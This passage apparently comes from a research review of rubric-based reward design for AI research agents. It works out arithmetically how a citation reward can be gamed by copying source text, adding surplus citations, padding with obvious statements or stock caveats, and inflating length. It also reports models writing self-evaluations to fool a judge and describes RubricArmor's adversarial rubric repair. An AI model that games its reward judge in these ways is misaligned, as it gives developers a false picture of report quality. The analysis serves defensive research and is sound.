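Shao and colleagues mention agents that copy retrieved text word for word to raise citation precision, the share of citations that support the claims they accompany. They give this as an example of a fault that a negative criterion can suppress, but they don't report how often it happens. Their citation reward could encourage such copying. A copied sentence scores the full 1 because its source supports it exactly, while a conclusion drawn from several sources, which is more useful to the reader, scores 0.67 if the judge finds only partial support.

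Suppose a report has ten cited claims, of which six have full support and four are conclusions with partial support. If all the citations are real, the citation reward is

0.6 × (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.67) ÷ 10 + 0.4 = 0.92

Replacing the four conclusions with sentences copied from the sources raises the citation score to 1. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, citations count for 20% of the total, so a similar gain would add about 0.016 to the reward. GRPO can magnify even a difference this small when the other scores are close. Criteria that ask for synthesis discourage copying, because copied extracts are unlikely to meet them.

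The same formula encourages surplus citations. The judge reads all the extracts cited for a claim together, so one good source can be enough to support the claim even if several others are useless. An extra citation does little harm to the score and might turn partial support into full support. Leaving out a citation is riskier, because an uncited claim scores zero if the judge marks it as needing one.

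Obvious statements can also raise the score, since a sentence that needs no citation scores 1. Adding ten such statements to the example report would raise the average claim score from 0.87 to 0.93, and the citation reward from 0.92 to 0.96. This arithmetic shows only what the reward would favour. The number of citations in an agent's reports doesn't show how many are surplus.

### Length, headings and stock caveats

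ResearchRubrics provides some evidence on length from agents that search. It found a link between report length and score, but it studied finished products, so it can't show whether training made the reports longer.

Training can improve coverage without making reports less readable. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter search agent with rubric rewards that take citations into account. On DeepResearch Bench, its comprehensiveness score rose from 29.6 to 33.9 and its readability score from 41.0 to 43.8, the opposite of the pattern in the medical answers. However, the judge used predefined rubrics for both scores, so the test could miss the same things that a training rubric misses. The paper also uses these reports to test how well the training carries over to open-ended research, so they don't show what happens when an agent trains directly on long reports.

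The clearest evidence on headings and stock caveats comes from models that don't search. The medical policy added extra disclaimers, and the experiments on rubric dropout produced repeated headings. A research agent could pick up the same habits if its rubric rewards clear structure and acknowledged limitations, because a judge can find a heading or a sentence about limitations without deciding whether it helps the reader.

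### Penalties for length

The simplest way to limit padding is to add a length term to the reward. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes the common versions. Some methods subtract a fixed amount once an answer passes a limit, some increase the penalty as the answer grows, and others base the penalty on the lengths of the other answers in the group.

*Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) uses a target length. In early trials, summaries ran to as much as five times the target. The paper's length reward is

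exp(−|target length − actual length| ÷ target length)

A summary of the right length gets 1, one twice as long gets 0.37, and one five times as long gets 0.02. Counting tokens controlled the length much better than counting sentences.

*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) compared training with and without a length penalty. Without the penalty, the answers grew rapidly while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length. With it, both grew moderately and the answers stayed shorter. These results show that a penalty can control length, but not that it improves research reports.

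A small length penalty may not be enough to keep reports from growing. Dr.Credit gives length 5% of the reward and the rubric 70%. If its length reward had the form above, doubling a report from the target length would lower the total reward by about 0.03. Meeting one more of ten equally weighted criteria would add 0.07, so doubling the length to do so would still raise the total reward.

A large length penalty removes useful detail along with padding. A table on twenty countries needs more space than a definition, so a developer would have to set the target length for each question.

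### Penalties for false claims

Negative criteria target a fault more directly, but there is little evidence for them. In Shao and colleagues' experiment with a single question, irrelevant Python programs became rarer after a model added criteria against them. Mahmoud and colleagues also cite He and colleagues, who saw models write long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge and proposed criteria against such tricks. In both cases, the fault had to appear before anyone could write a criterion against it.

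A developer could deduct points for each false claim instead of using a single criterion for the whole report. Each additional false claim would then lower the reward. In the earlier example, a penalty of 2 points per false claim, out of 10 positive points, would lower the reward from 0.70 before the guesses to 0.60 after them. But the judge would need evidence to find the false claims.

Shao and colleagues' citation reward checks whether the cited extracts support each claim, but a fully supported claim can still be false if the source is wrong. The method in *Chaining the Evidence* also takes citations into account, and it scored 37.5 on DeepResearch Bench, compared with 34.8 for plain GRPO. However, those scores measure comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability, not the number of false claims.

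Another approach is to look for errors in the finished answer. Shao and colleagues do this with RLAC, which trains a critic to pick out a fact that is probably wrong. The critic chooses what to check after reading the answer, so nobody has to predict the error.

### Attacking the rubric before training

RubricArmor, the method that Yang, Zhang and colleagues introduce, looks for gaps in a rubric before the policy can exploit them. It starts with a rubric written by a language model and repeats these steps:

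1. An attacker writes a bad answer that is meant to pass every criterion, and names its fault.
2. The judge grades the answer. If it gets full marks, a separate quality judge decides whether the fault is real and serious.
3. If it is, a repair agent revises the rubric. Each criterion must check one requirement, state the facts needed to check it and not overlap with the others.
4. The judge grades the bad answer again. The method keeps the revision only if the answer now fails a criterion and a reviewing agent confirms that the revision catches the fault without damaging the rest of the rubric.

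The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers for which existing benchmarks identify the better one. The better answer got the higher score 77.1% of the time with RubricArmor, 74.0% with the strongest earlier method and 70.1% with the unrepaired rubrics (ties counted as half). Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults without writing an answer, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that passed the rubric but weren't deliberately bad. The method apparently needs a concrete bad answer to show what the rubric misses.

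The repaired rubrics were hardly longer. On one group of tests, the average rose from 4.4 criteria to 4.7, so most repairs must have made existing criteria more precise or replaced them. This partly avoids the problem of listing faults. For example, a criterion that states the definition of convergence rules out wrong definitions that a criterion merely asking for one could accept.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues also trained three small policies on 2,000 chat requests. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B's answers won on AlpacaEval after training with different rubrics.

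| Rubrics used in training | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.7% | 28.9% |
| Written directly by a model | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| RocketEval | 36.2% | 32.4% |
| ChasingTail | 40.0% | 31.9% |
| RubricArmor | 39.6% | 33.6% |

RubricArmor has the best adjusted score, but its gain over the untrained policy shrinks from 11.9 points to 4.7 after the adjustment. Much of the improvement with repaired rubrics may therefore still come from longer answers. The researchers call these results indirect evidence that the method reduces reward hacking.

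The attacker also looks only for bad answers that get full marks, but a policy can get worse long before its answers score that high. At the end of training, Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy met 42.5% of presence-based criteria by weight, so it could still gain points by adding material, whether or not a bad answer could pass the whole rubric. Finding that weakness would require an attack that starts with an ordinary answer and looks for changes that raise its score while making it worse.

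For research reports, such an attack could replace conclusions with copied extracts or add doubtful claims and unnecessary citations. The quality judge would then need the sources to recognise that the report had got worse, and any mistake it made could end up in the rubric.
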